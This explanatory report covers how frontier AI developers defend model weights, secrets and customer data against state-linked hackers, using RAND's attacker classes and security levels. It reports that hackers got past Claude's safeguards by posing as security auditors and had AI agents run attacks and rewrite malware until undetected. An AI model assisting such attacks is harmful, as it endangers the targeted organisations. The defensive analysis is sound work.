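# How frontier AI developers defend themselves against state-linked hacking, including North Korean groups

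## What a frontier AI developer has to protect

A frontier AI developer trains artificial intelligence models at or near the highest capability available at the time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known examples. These companies hold trained models, the unpublished methods behind them, customer records and, lately, research findings that matter well outside AI, all of which a foreign government might want. Several governments, including North Korea's, run or tolerate hacking groups that steal from companies abroad. In the papers it filed for its 2026 share offering, Anthropic listed theft by nation-states, state-sponsored hackers and its own insiders (people with legitimate access who misuse it) as a business risk, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

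The consequences of theft vary greatly among a frontier AI developer's assets. The company can change a stolen password within minutes, but it can never retrieve a stolen copy of a trained model. It therefore helps to identify what could be stolen before considering how to defend it.

### How a model is made, and where its copies sit

A large language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which start out close to random. During training, a cluster of thousands of specialised processors runs text through the model, which predicts each next piece. Software measures how wrong each prediction was and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. After weeks or months, the weights encode what the model can do. Further training on examples and human feedback turns the raw model into a usable product. Because training software saves the weights to disk at intervals, so that a hardware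 fault does not destroy the run, copies exist well before the model is finished.

To serve the model, the developer loads the weights into the memory of other servers. Customers send requests through an application programming interface (API) and receive answers, but never the weights. A popular model needs many such servers, often in several data centres, and each group of servers needs its own copy of the weights. If a cloud company sells access to the model from its own machines, those machines hold copies too, and backups add more.

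*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the US research organisation RAND, sorts the places where model weights are held into five environments: training, research on trained models, internal use by the company's staff, the public API, and "on-premises" deployment, where a separate organisation runs the model on its own systems. A thief needs only one copy, and RAND warns that however well a company guards its main store, a thief can still steal the weights from a less secure copy. Even for fairly modest protection, RAND advises keeping all copies on a small number of monitored systems.

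### Weights

Whoever steals a model's weights gets the result of its training without paying for it. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. It put the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). That figure excludes the cost of acquiring suitable servers, which would be a small obstacle for a government. Besides computing hardware, the thief needs only the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, and RAND thought a thief might infer that from the weights themselves.

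A stolen copy of the model also runs without the developer's filters, account bans and usage monitoring, because these are part of the service it offers the public.

A stolen model keeps working indefinitely, but the head start it gives the thief is temporary. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of language-model performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate holds, a model that only one company could afford to train today would take about an eighth of the computing power in two years, and many others could build its equal. This reduces the commercial value of a theft more than the danger of misuse, because a model that can help with an attack on a power grid can still do so after better models appear.

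Once a model's files circulate, neither the developer nor anyone else can recall them. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Neither leak is known to have been a state operation.

### Source code and algorithmic secrets

Algorithmic secrets are the unpublished methods, code and experimental results that make training cheaper or models better. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call them "algorithmic insights" and include designs and data-cleaning methods used before and during training, techniques applied to a model afterwards, and tricks for running it faster or getting better answers from it. Much of this is in source code. Mint reported that, according to people familiar with OpenAI's systems, one large code repository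 there holds the company's algorithmic secrets but probably not its weights. The same method may also be recorded in a design document, a chat thread and a slide deck, and remembered by the people who worked on it.

A thief who steals a training technique gains the ability to build better models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite as an example reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who stole it before publication would have had no model to run, but could have made every language model they trained afterwards much more usable.

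A training recipe is of little use to a thief who lacks the computing power, data and engineers to carry it out, though the thief could still sell it to someone better equipped. Some methods need far fewer resources. Techniques for improving an already trained model, for example, are cheap enough for a small team to use on a model that anyone can download.

The study cites the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of how valuable good methods can be. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models matched leading American ones on several benchmarks with roughly a tenth of the computing power, thanks in part to algorithmic innovations, including distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). However, the company's published figure of $5.6 million for training V3 left out all the earlier research and experiments, and analysts put its total hardware spending at well over $500 million. The study does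 not present DeepSeek as a case of stolen code.

An algorithmic secret can lose its value when a better method replaces it or someone else discovers it independently. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that a secret stays valuable for anywhere from weeks to years. Like stolen weights, a stolen secret cannot be taken back. The company may not learn of the loss, because a short idea can be passed on in conversation. Experts at the study's workshop said that even the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design on which today's language models are based, is compact enough to have leaked through an overheard phone call.

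RAND's 2024 study concentrated on weights, partly because they combine all the other inputs and partly because they are easier to guard, since a frontier model fills terabytes and few people need to read the whole file. The 2026 study argues that certain secrets are in some respects more valuable than any single model. Which theft would do more harm seems to depend on the thief. A group that cannot train a large model gains most from a finished one, while a state with its own strong laboratories may gain more from the secrets. Stolen weights can also reveal some of the methods that produced them.

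### Training data and customer data

Raw training data is probably the least exclusive asset on the list. Developers scrape much of it from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, RAND noted, and a determined rival can do the same. The value lies in how the developer selected and cleaned the data, and in any material that experts wrote only for the company. A thief benefits from that work without having to repeat it, for as long as the data stays useful for training. The developer cannot retrieve a stolen dataset, but it keeps its own copy and loses only exclusive use of the data.

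Theft of customer data harms people outside the company. Users enter medical questions, contracts and unreleased program code into these systems. Some of this information stops being sensitive within days, but a health record stays sensitive for a lifetime, and the company can't undo the theft of either. A foreign intelligence service might be more interested in a ministry or defence supplier among the AI company's clients than in the company itself. CBS News reported that Anthropic's filing lists users' personal data among the things hackers could reach. Such filings describe possible risks, so the listing is not evidence of a breach.

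### Credentials and signing keys

Passwords and keys are valuable because of what they give access to. The most common kind of credential in modern systems is the access token, a string of characters that proves to a service that a user has already signed in. Anyone who holds one can often skip the password. A developer can recover from losing credentials better than from other losses, because it can revoke them. When outside researchers obtained tokens belonging to OpenAI employees in July 2026, the company revoked them and limited what such tokens could do, Mint reported. Revoking a token ends the access but does not help with files that someone has already read.

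A signing key is a secret number that a company uses to sign its software so that other machines accept it as genuine. A thief who has the key can pass off tampered software as the company's own until the company withdraws the key. The company must also issue new keys and certificates (digital documents that identify a key's owner) and sign its software again, which can be a large job. The US National Security Agency (NSA), in an advisory covered by iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*, described certificates and signatures as "a common dependency across many systems" because identity checks, encrypted connections and software distribution all rely on them.

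Keys that decrypt stored weights need the most care. If a thief has copied the encrypted file, changing the key later protects only new copies, and anyone with the old key can still decrypt the stolen one. NSA guidance from April 2024 recommended encrypting weights, outputs and logs and keeping the keys in a hardware security module, a separate device built to hold keys and guard against their extraction, according to IT Brew's *NSA rolls out security guidance for companies using AI systems* (2024).

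### Unpublished findings and the encryption warning of December 2026

Frontier AI developers now also have to protect discoveries that affect the security of encryption. On 2 December 2026 the NSA announced that frontier AI companies had privately told the US government of such discoveries, which affect some encryption systems now in use. It called these discoveries, together with the prospect of quantum computers, "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", and told operators of sensitive military and intelligence networks to speed up their move to newer standards immediately (Hindustan Times, *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*).

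The same day, the NSA, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said jointly that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in use. Experts quoted in Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* also did not take the announcements to mean that current encryption was broken.

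Very little is public about the discoveries. A US official declined to name the companies and said only that the warning concerned something other than the result Anthropic had published two days earlier. That result dealt with the mathematics behind post-quantum encryption, the newer schemes meant to withstand quantum computers. iTnews reported that an independent panel of cryptographers judged it to fall far short of compromising the current standards. Matthew Prince, head of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, confirmed that his company had received a briefing on "something" and called it a big deal, but outsiders cannot check that claim.

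Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam told ITPro that the two government statements address different questions. Because the NSA signed both, his reading is more plausible than that of ITPro's *Confused by warnings?*, which presented them as a disagreement. Well-implemented encryption still protects data today, but spies already record encrypted traffic in the hope of decrypting it later, a practice known as "harvest now, decrypt later". Anything that must stay secret for ten years would therefore be at risk if a way to decrypt it appeared in five.

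This creates a new kind of asset for the developer to protect. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* points out that AI companies have shown that hackers can get into their systems, so any code-breaking method they discover may also be open to theft. A thief could use the method to read other people's new traffic until the weak schemes had been replaced worldwide, which US and British officials hope to achieve by the start of 2031. Traffic that a spy agency had already recorded would stay readable indefinitely. The developer can speed up the replacement by warning those who need to upgrade, as these companies did, but it can do nothing to protect the recordings.

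A zero-day, a software flaw that attackers can use before the software's maker has a fix, is a similar asset on a smaller scale. If a developer's models find one, its details are worth stealing until the maker issues a patch and users install it.

### What "state-linked" means and how investigators decide

A state-linked group is a hacking group that a government runs, directs or tolerates. It may be a military unit, a contractor working on government orders, or a criminal gang that the police leave alone because it is useful. Investigators can rarely tell from the outside which kind of group it is.

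Investigators start by comparing the malicious code, the servers and domain names that controlled it, the hours when the intruders were typing, and the choice of victim. They group intrusions that share enough of these traits into a cluster and give it a working name. Tying the cluster to a government takes different evidence, such as an operator's real internet address that he once forgot to hide, payments that lead to an official body, or intercepted messages. Intelligence agencies have more of this evidence than private firms do, and the agencies often publish their conclusions without the proof.

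Each security firm sees mainly its own customers' incidents, so each groups them slightly differently and uses its own names for the groups. The best-known North Korean group is the Lazarus Group to most journalists, Hidden Cobra in US government notices, Diamond Sleet to Microsoft and Labyrinth Chollima to the security firm CrowdStrike. These names are not exact synonyms. Some writers use "Lazarus" for all North Korean state hacking, and others use it for one team. A reader who adds up incidents from different reports can easily count one twice or mistake two separate incidents for one.

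Intruders also plant false evidence. The malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea carried traces that pointed to Lazarus, but the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. Careful investigators therefore rate their confidence in each finding, commonly as low, moderate or high. The rating reflects the quality of the evidence and can differ within one case. An analyst may be highly confident that the same people carried out two break-ins but only moderately confident about which government they serve.

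A developer can act before it knows who the intruder is, because it revokes a stolen token the same way whoever took it. Attribution is more useful afterwards, when the developer has to judge whether the intruder has the hardware to run a stolen model and how likely they are to try again.

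## Working out which states attack AI developers

An AI developer can study its own security logs and accounts published by others to learn which states might attack it. The logs show only the attacks that someone noticed. Published accounts are plentiful but vary widely in quality, so the developer has to assess their reliability before relying on them.

The strongest evidence is confirmation by the victim or a court that an AI developer was attacked. Journalists' reports based on unnamed sources count for less, because outsiders cannot check what those sources know. The weakest evidence, which is also by far the most plentiful, comes from attacks on other technology firms. Defenders can only infer from these what a hacking group might do to an AI company. This ranking covers whether an attack happened and who the target was; confidence about which state was behind it is a separate question.

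### The confirmed attempt on OpenAI's staff

In May 2024 an outside security team warned OpenAI that hackers were sending some of its employees spear phishing emails, which are deceptive messages aimed at particular people. The senders posed as ChatGPT users who needed help and attached what looked like error messages. According to OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024), anyone who opened the attachment would have seen a harmless document while a hidden program let the hackers control the computer and copy its files.

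The emails went to both work and personal addresses. OpenAI contacted the employees it thought the hackers had targeted and found that its existing controls had kept the messages out of their work mailboxes. It said the attempts on staff accounts had failed. The personal addresses still matter to a defender because a company's email filter doesn't cover them.

Researchers track the group as SweetSpecter. It appeared in 2023, and its earlier reported targets were political bodies in the Middle East, Africa and Asia. OpenAI believed this was the first time anyone had publicly identified a US AI company as one of the group's targets.

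The attack is well established, but the state behind it is less certain. OpenAI called the group "a suspected China-based adversary" but did not say that it worked for the Chinese government or explain what it wanted. Fiegerman (2024), in *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees*, connected the case with fears that Beijing wants to steal from leading US AI companies. That worry is reasonable, but it goes further than OpenAI's account.

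In March 2024, US prosecutors also charged an insider, a former Google engineer, with stealing AI secrets for a Chinese firm (BNN Bloomberg, 2024).

### Misusing a model and breaking into its developer

SweetSpecter also used ChatGPT. While tracing the servers behind the emails, OpenAI found accounts on the same infrastructure. Their users had asked about known software flaws and requested help with scripts. OpenAI banned the accounts and concluded that ChatGPT's answers had given the group only what it could have found in public sources.

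A group that misuses a model in this way has only a customer account and receives only the model's answers, while a group that breaks into the developer can reach whatever is on the machines it gets into. Developers deal with misuse by monitoring and banning accounts, but stopping a break-in means protecting staff, networks and stored files. News reports often confuse the two, and a headline about hackers using a company's AI can leave readers thinking someone hacked the company.

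The best-known case of AI misuse is easy to mistake for an attack on the developer. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that Chinese state hackers had used its Claude model that September to attack about 30 organisations. The model did 80% to 90% of the work and as many as four break-ins succeeded, according to Mint's *Chinese hackers used Anthropic’s AI to automate cyberattacks*. The hackers got past Claude's safeguards by claiming to carry out security audits for the targets. The targets included technology firms, but Anthropic described no break-in at its own offices or data centres. Anthropic had high confidence that the Chinese government backed the campaign, but no independent agency had confirmed this at the time, according to Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*.

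The most detailed public case involving Russia and a frontier AI developer is also one of misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking operation that used Claude at every stage of its attacks, from choosing whom to phish to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Anthropic considered its findings consistent with public reports linking the operation to Midnight Blizzard, which Microsoft says the US and British governments attribute to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. The hackers targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. They copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and spent several days reverse-engineering the software of a drone's vision system. Anthropic lists ministries, embassies, think tanks and defence companies among the targets, but no AI developers.

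BNN Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had closed accounts linked to Iran and China that used its models for coding help and research. Anthropic's 2026 report also accused Chinese companies of copying Claude's abilities through distillation. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* covered distillation alongside the Russian operation, although they are different problems.

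A developer can learn from misuse of its models which groups are active and what they are looking for, but misuse doesn't show that a group intends to attack the developer. Still, OpenAI discovered SweetSpecter's accounts because it was investigating emails from the group, so it makes sense for the team that bans abusive customers to share what it finds with the team that guards the network.

### What unnamed officials said about Artex

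On 4 December 2026 the New York Times reported that hackers linked to China were probably behind recent break-ins at US government agencies. Several of the attacks involved Artex, a free program that uses AI to automate penetration testing, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The operator sets a goal, and AI agents plan and carry out the steps (Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework*, 2026). Officials told the New York Times that a Chinese engineer released Artex in the summer of 2026 to help defenders, and that hackers adapted it (Hindustan Times' *China-linked hackers likely breached US agencies like FBI and CIA, using AI*).

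The officials were quite confident that China-affiliated hackers had entered an unclassified system that the CIA and other agencies use to analyse public information. They were less sure about the breach of the FBI's National Crime Information Center, for which they and outside experts called China-linked hackers using Artex the likely culprits, according to Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026). Nobody has established whether the intruders obtained anything especially sensitive. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* reported that the FBI, in a 13 November alert about Artex, neither connected the tool to these break-ins nor blamed China for them.

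The use of Artex alone is weak evidence of Chinese involvement, though Inquisitr also cited a New York Post article that treated it as a major sign. Anyone can download the program, and by early November researchers had found more than 1,600 Artex control panels exposed on the internet. Microsoft's list of users includes two North Korean groups, Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet, as well as financially motivated criminals. The officials haven't published any stronger evidence.

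The story is also only indirect evidence about attacks on AI developers, because the targets were government agencies. If the officials are right, it shows that Chinese groups will try a new tool on important targets within months of its release. Dakota Cary, who studies Chinese hacking at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told the Times that China's security services are often among the first to try new tools.

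### What attacks on other technology firms suggest

The most widely cited figures on state hacking of technology companies come from the security firm CrowdStrike. In June 2026 it reported that China-linked groups carried out more than 58% of the state-sponsored "targeted intrusions" it observed in the sector between April 2025 and March 2026. CrowdStrike (2026) headed its press release "China Steals AI Capabilities It Can’t Build". In a blog post, it more cautiously inferred from China's drive for technological self-sufficiency that AI capabilities are "likely a high-value target".

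The blog post's wording fits the evidence better. The study covered hardware, semiconductors, software and IT services together, and CrowdStrike did not name the companies attacked, according to Claims Journal's *Chinese Hackers Pose Biggest Espionage Threat to Tech Firms, CrowdStrike Says* (2026). Readers therefore can't tell whether any were frontier AI developers. However, Adam Meyers, who runs CrowdStrike's work on hacking groups, said the threat extends to the major AI laboratories and to smaller developers of specialised models.

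China's lead also depends on which groups CrowdStrike counted. TechInformed reported that the breakdown leaves out Famous Chollima, a North Korean group whose members get hired for remote jobs under false identities, because it is so active that it would have skewed the figures. In a separate count of intrusions carried out by a person at the keyboard, the group accounted for 47% of all state activity. If both counts covered the same incidents, which CrowdStrike does not claim, including the group would raise North Korea's share to about 59% and cut China's to about 31%. Leaving it out is reasonable in a study of espionage, but both figures matter to a developer that hires remote engineers.

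In October 2026 Microsoft said that a Chinese state-aligned group it calls Storm-0940 had compromised ConnectWise, an IT services firm rather than an AI developer, in a campaign against hundreds of organisations. Hindustan Times' *IT firm ConnectWise hit by China-linked hackers in targeted global attack* quoted ConnectWise's chief executive as agreeing that such a group appeared to be responsible. The hackers obtained credentials belonging to ConnectWise's backup product, which already had permission to enter its customers' Microsoft accounts, and used them to try to reach those customers. The sectors they targeted included semiconductors and software. Most attempts failed, and Microsoft cautioned that a successful sign-in did not necessarily mean the hackers had taken any data (Singh, 2026, *Chinese-linked hackers use AI to compromise firms globally*).

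Microsoft (2025) had earlier described another Chinese group, Silk Typhoon, using stolen keys to move from one victim into the networks of that victim's customers. AI developers also buy software and services from other companies, so a Chinese group might attack them through a supplier. This inference is much firmer than one drawn from a sector-wide percentage, because it is based on the known habits of two groups.

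### China's denials

China denies these accusations. After the CrowdStrike study, its embassy in Washington said that China "opposes hacking activities and fights such activities in accordance with the law", and it gave almost the same answer about ConnectWise. An embassy spokesman called Anthropic's 2025 attribution "unfounded speculation". In December 2026 another spokesman, Liu Chang, called the accusations over the US agencies "politically motivated disinformation".

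Chinese officials also present their country as a potential victim. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reported that Chen Yixin, head of the Ministry of State Security, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a growing danger to China's infrastructure. Chen did not claim that anyone had used either model against China, and he did not discuss China's own hacking.

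The Chinese government gives much the same denial whether the evidence is strong or weak, so outsiders can learn very little about a particular case from its denial. The evidence is stronger when a victim and an outside investigator agree, as they did in the ConnectWise case, although ConnectWise relied partly on Microsoft's analysis.

### Whether a state has stolen frontier weights

As of early December 2026, no developer, government or court had publicly confirmed that a state had stolen the weights of a frontier model.

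This does not prove that no such theft has happened. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a company may not notice, and one that does may have reasons to keep quiet. There is also some reason to think a capable state could succeed. On the same day as the Artex story, the Financial Times reported on security reviews that placed Anthropic and OpenAI at or below the third of RAND's five levels of protection. According to Gupta, in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, that may be too little to stop a sophisticated state operation. Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to its systems, and that the company limits what it says about its defences to avoid helping attackers (Khaleej Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026)). The reviews concern how well the companies could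 resist an attack and are not evidence that one succeeded.

### What each state is likely to want

Few attacks on AI developers have been confirmed, so a defender has to reason partly from motive. The table gives each state's share of the targeted intrusions in CrowdStrike's study, as TechInformed reported them, and the aims investigators have described, while the last column is inference.

| State | Share of targeted intrusions | Main aims | Likely to seek at an AI developer |
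|---|---|---|---|
| China | 58.5% | Technology and intelligence | Weights, algorithmic secrets, ways into customers' systems |
| North Korea | 22%, without Famous Chollima | Money, with intelligence second | Salaries, credentials, anything it can sell or use for extortion |
| Iran | 14.6% | Intelligence, at times destruction | Customer data, systems it could disrupt |
| Russia | 4.9% | Intelligence, at times destruction | Data on Ukrainian, diplomatic and defence customers |

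Chinese companies train large models, so China could quickly use both stolen weights and unpublished methods. Its intelligence services may care more about the developer's customers. CrowdStrike found that China-linked groups look for ways to get from technology firms into their customers' systems. OpenAI (2025) described accounts with the hallmarks of Chinese intelligence work whose users were targeting Taiwan's semiconductor sector.

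North Korea's false applicants, once hired, earn money for the government through their salaries, whether or not they steal anything. A group that needs cash has little immediate use for stolen model weights, because it would have to run them on expensive hardware or sell them to someone who could. Stolen credentials are easier to turn into money. But the threat from North Korea is not purely financial. Microsoft's *Cyberattacker techniques, tools, and infrastructure* describes Onyx Sleet as gathering intelligence and another North Korean group, Moonstone Sleet, as pursuing both money and espionage. The FBI warned in January 2025 that North Korean remote workers had copied proprietary data from their employers. Someone who took a job for the salary may later have access that a North Korean spy agency wants.

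The Russian case at Anthropic suggests that the group wanted technology for the war in Ukraine. If so, it would value a drone manufacturer's conversations more than a general training method. One operation is weak evidence of Russia's priorities, though, especially since Russia has several intelligence services.

### How AI tools change the cost of an attack

In 2024, OpenAI said that its models had given SweetSpecter no new capability. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that a hacktivist, several criminals and a state espionage operator had each attacked many victims in campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they show what is possible but not how common such campaigns are.

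Attackers with little money or training probably gain the most from AI. Martin reported that a Chinese-speaking group whose members included two undergraduates had used Claude to find several zero-days in a major security product. An intelligence service already employs people who can do this, so it mainly gains speed and the ability to attack many organisations at once. AI may therefore help poorer states catch up with richer ones.

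Storm-0940's campaign shows how much an attacker can now try with little effort. Over five days in October 2026, it made more than 151,000 attempts to sign in to 327 accounts at eight organisations, peaking at 2,900 a minute. Microsoft saw none succeed, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains*. The group instead used the stolen ConnectWise credentials to get into customers' systems, in some cases gaining high-level access in less than three hours. Help Net Security described another attack in which an AI agent took five minutes to go from searching public code for passwords to copying data out of a store for secret keys.

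Some of the burden moves to defenders. Security products often recognise malicious software by features investigators have seen before, so hackers used to have to write new tools by hand. The Russian group in the Anthropic case had AI agents check whether security products detected its software and rewrite it until it went undetected. An FBI official said in CyberScoop's *FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries* that defenders also have to install software fixes more often because people are finding flaws faster.

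The savings have limits. Microsoft found that Artex uses existing techniques and by default does nothing to conceal its activity, so its rapid bursts stand out in logs. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said such tools "trade stealth for speed", though it expects later ones may be stealthier. In September 2026, shortly before the ConnectWise attack, Martin wrote that reports of software flaws had reached record levels without a matching rise in attacks.

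For an AI developer, this means an unpatched server or a password left in public code is now much more likely to attract an intruder quickly. Copying terabytes of weights still requires stealth, and the current tools are weakest at that. Now that hacking skill is easier to obtain, it is also harder to work out who is responsible for an attack. Anthropic's investigators no longer treat an attack's sophistication as a reliable sign of who is behind it, so a developer that finds a skilful intruder in its network can't assume that a state sent them.

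## Choosing which attackers the defences must stop

A developer that can't tell who is attacking it can still plan for what attackers are able to do. No company can keep everyone out, so each developer has to decide how skilled, well funded and patient an attacker its defences must stop. That decision affects whom the company hires, how it builds its data centres and how fast its researchers can work.

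Most of the vocabulary for this decision comes from RAND's 2024 study of model weights. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior employees of frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. They divided attackers into five classes, listed the ways someone could steal weights, and estimated which classes could use each one. They used those estimates to define five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the attacker class with the same number.

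### Five classes of attacker

RAND labels the classes OC1 to OC5, for "operational capacity". Each class describes an operation rather than the group behind it, so one group can run operations in several classes. The table follows the definitions that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted in 2026.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Starting advantages | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
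| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | Professional hackers, or skilled groups on low-priority jobs |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure, or an insider's access | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
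| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | State resources, such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

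RAND's OC3 category groups insiders with criminal gangs. The fit is awkward because a disgruntled researcher has far less money and hacking skill than a gang but already has access to the company's systems. RAND grouped them because a robust defence against either costs about the same, although the measures only partly overlap.

The budgets leave out what an attacker has already built. A state that has spent years finding software flaws can reuse them at little extra cost, so RAND warned that the full price of developing an attack overstates what the next one will cost that state.

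The number of attempts also matters. RAND estimated that the top cyber-capable nations can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, and it defined SL4 as protection that would "likely" stop most of them. If a defence stops 95% of such operations and a company faces ten independent ones, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

### Where North Korean groups fall on the scale

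RAND's definitions name no countries, so which category North Korea belongs in is a matter of judgement. It arguably fits OC4 because its hackers work for a government that shields them from prosecution and can keep a team on one target for months. RAND cited an allegation that North Korea spends 10% to 20% of its military budget, or about $400 million to $800 million, on cyber operations. That would pay for at least 40 OC4 operations at $10 million each. However, RAND took the spending figure from a 2015 BBC article about a defector's warnings, so it is old and hard to check.

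The definition of OC4 also covers resources other than money, including hackers, people trained in human intelligence and physical operations, and a state's ability to intercept communications. North Korea probably has fewer such resources to use against an American company than China does. Many of its operations look more like those of a well-organised criminal gang, which would put them in OC3, and a batch of deceptive messages sent to many firms might be only OC2.

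A false applicant who gets hired becomes an insider, and RAND places insiders in OC3 even if their technical skills are modest. But if he passes his access to a North Korean intelligence agency, its hackers start with an insider's access, and the operation as a whole may be closer to OC4.

OC5 looks out of reach for North Korea, since a single OC5 operation could cost more than the highest figure alleged for the country's entire cyber spending. A developer could reasonably expect most North Korean attempts to be OC3 or lower, with an occasional one reaching OC4. RAND did not design SL3 to withstand OC4 attempts, so even occasional ones are a problem for a company that stops at SL3.

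### The routes to the weights

RAND identified 38 methods that could help an attacker steal model weights and sorted them into nine categories. It found evidence that attackers had already used the vast majority of these methods somewhere.

| Category | Routes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Unpatched software, zero-days |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Deceptive messages, exposed passwords |
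| Undermining access controls | 4 | Flaws or deliberate back doors in sign-in systems |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Wrong settings, less secure copies of the weights |
| AI-specific routes | 5 | Flaws in machine-learning software, distillation |
| Hard-to-get access to data or networks | 3 | Wiretaps, signals that leak from equipment |
| Physical access | 7 | Planted devices, armed break-ins |
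| Supply chain | 3 | Tampered equipment or code, suppliers with access to data |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribes, extortion, placing a candidate in a job |

The experts scored each route from 1 to 5 for each attacker class, based on how likely a single operation was to use it successfully against an ordinary technology company with SL1 defences. RAND then generally put the countermeasure for each route in the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1. Eight routes scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company that plans only for criminals may overlook them.

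Strong protection against one category of attack does not make up for weak protection against another. A company can patch every server on time and still lose its model weights to a bribed employee.

The scores are informed opinion. The experts gave similar answers about ordinary hacking but differed widely about eavesdropping, break-ins, suppliers and human spying. Several national security experts told RAND that most of the advanced state operations they knew of had never become public. If so, an assessment based on published cases will tend to underestimate states.

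Brass-Gershovich and colleagues counted 44 ways to steal algorithmic secrets. Six were new, including drawing information out of staff in conversation and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. Their experts thought that even an amateur could exploit exposed credentials or misconfigured systems, but they worried most about human intelligence operations.

### What each security level adds

Each of RAND's levels includes everything in the levels below it. SL1 should stop amateurs. A company at this level updates its software fairly regularly, gives staff only the access they need, logs who uses sensitive systems and requires a second proof of identity at sign-in. It gets much of this by using a modern cloud provider and ordinary security products.

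At SL2, the company does these basics thoroughly, which should stop most professional hackers looking for an easy target. It keeps weights on servers and off laptops, and holds the encryption keys in a separate management system. Staff sign in to sensitive systems with physical security keys, outside specialists review the defences, and someone qualified is always available to respond to an incident. RAND did not design SL2 to stop insiders and named them among the biggest remaining risks at that level.

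SL3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders. The company must assume an attacker may already have an employee's access or know of a flaw that nobody else has found. It reduces the number of people who can reach the weights and requires them to use software that prevents them from freely copying a model. Sensitive actions need approval from more than one person. An elite outside team, given the company's designs and code, tests its defences by attacking them, and decoy systems help catch intruders. The company also needs two independent layers of security, so that one failure does not expose the weights.

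At SL4, the company should be able to stop most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies. It can no longer rely on software alone at the most critical points, so hardware has to limit how fast data can leave the system that stores the weights. RAND also calls for confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory so that the machine's operator cannot read it. The company needs four independent layers of security, and it vets its investors, bans unauthorised devices near the weights and hires people with experience of intelligence agencies.

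SL5 is meant to stop the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities. Apart from copies serving customers, the weights sit on a network with no connection to the outside world. The company makes its own hardware and software or buys them only from extremely reliable sources, and it protects executives and other people who handle sensitive material. RAND asked for eight independent layers of defence and protection equivalent to that given to top-secret US intelligence. In 2024 it said that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

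RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the top levels. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about whether a company must cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens. RAND offered the levels as rough benchmarks, so carrying out every SL4 measure does not prove that a company can stop a state.

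A developer can also choose different levels for different assets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that aims for level 4 for its weights but only level 2 for its algorithmic secrets, because it thinks spies are more likely to target the weights. This choice is risky if the likely thief is a state that would gain more from the secrets.

### What the developers say they can stop

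Anthropic calls its current set of stronger protections AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It introduced them because its models might help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic applied ASL-3 to some of its models in May 2025 and says this showed the standard was feasible.

Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 standard in May 2025. Until then, the standard excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers that defences had to stop. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. This made ASL-3 easier to meet but left out some of the people RAND's third level is supposed to stop.

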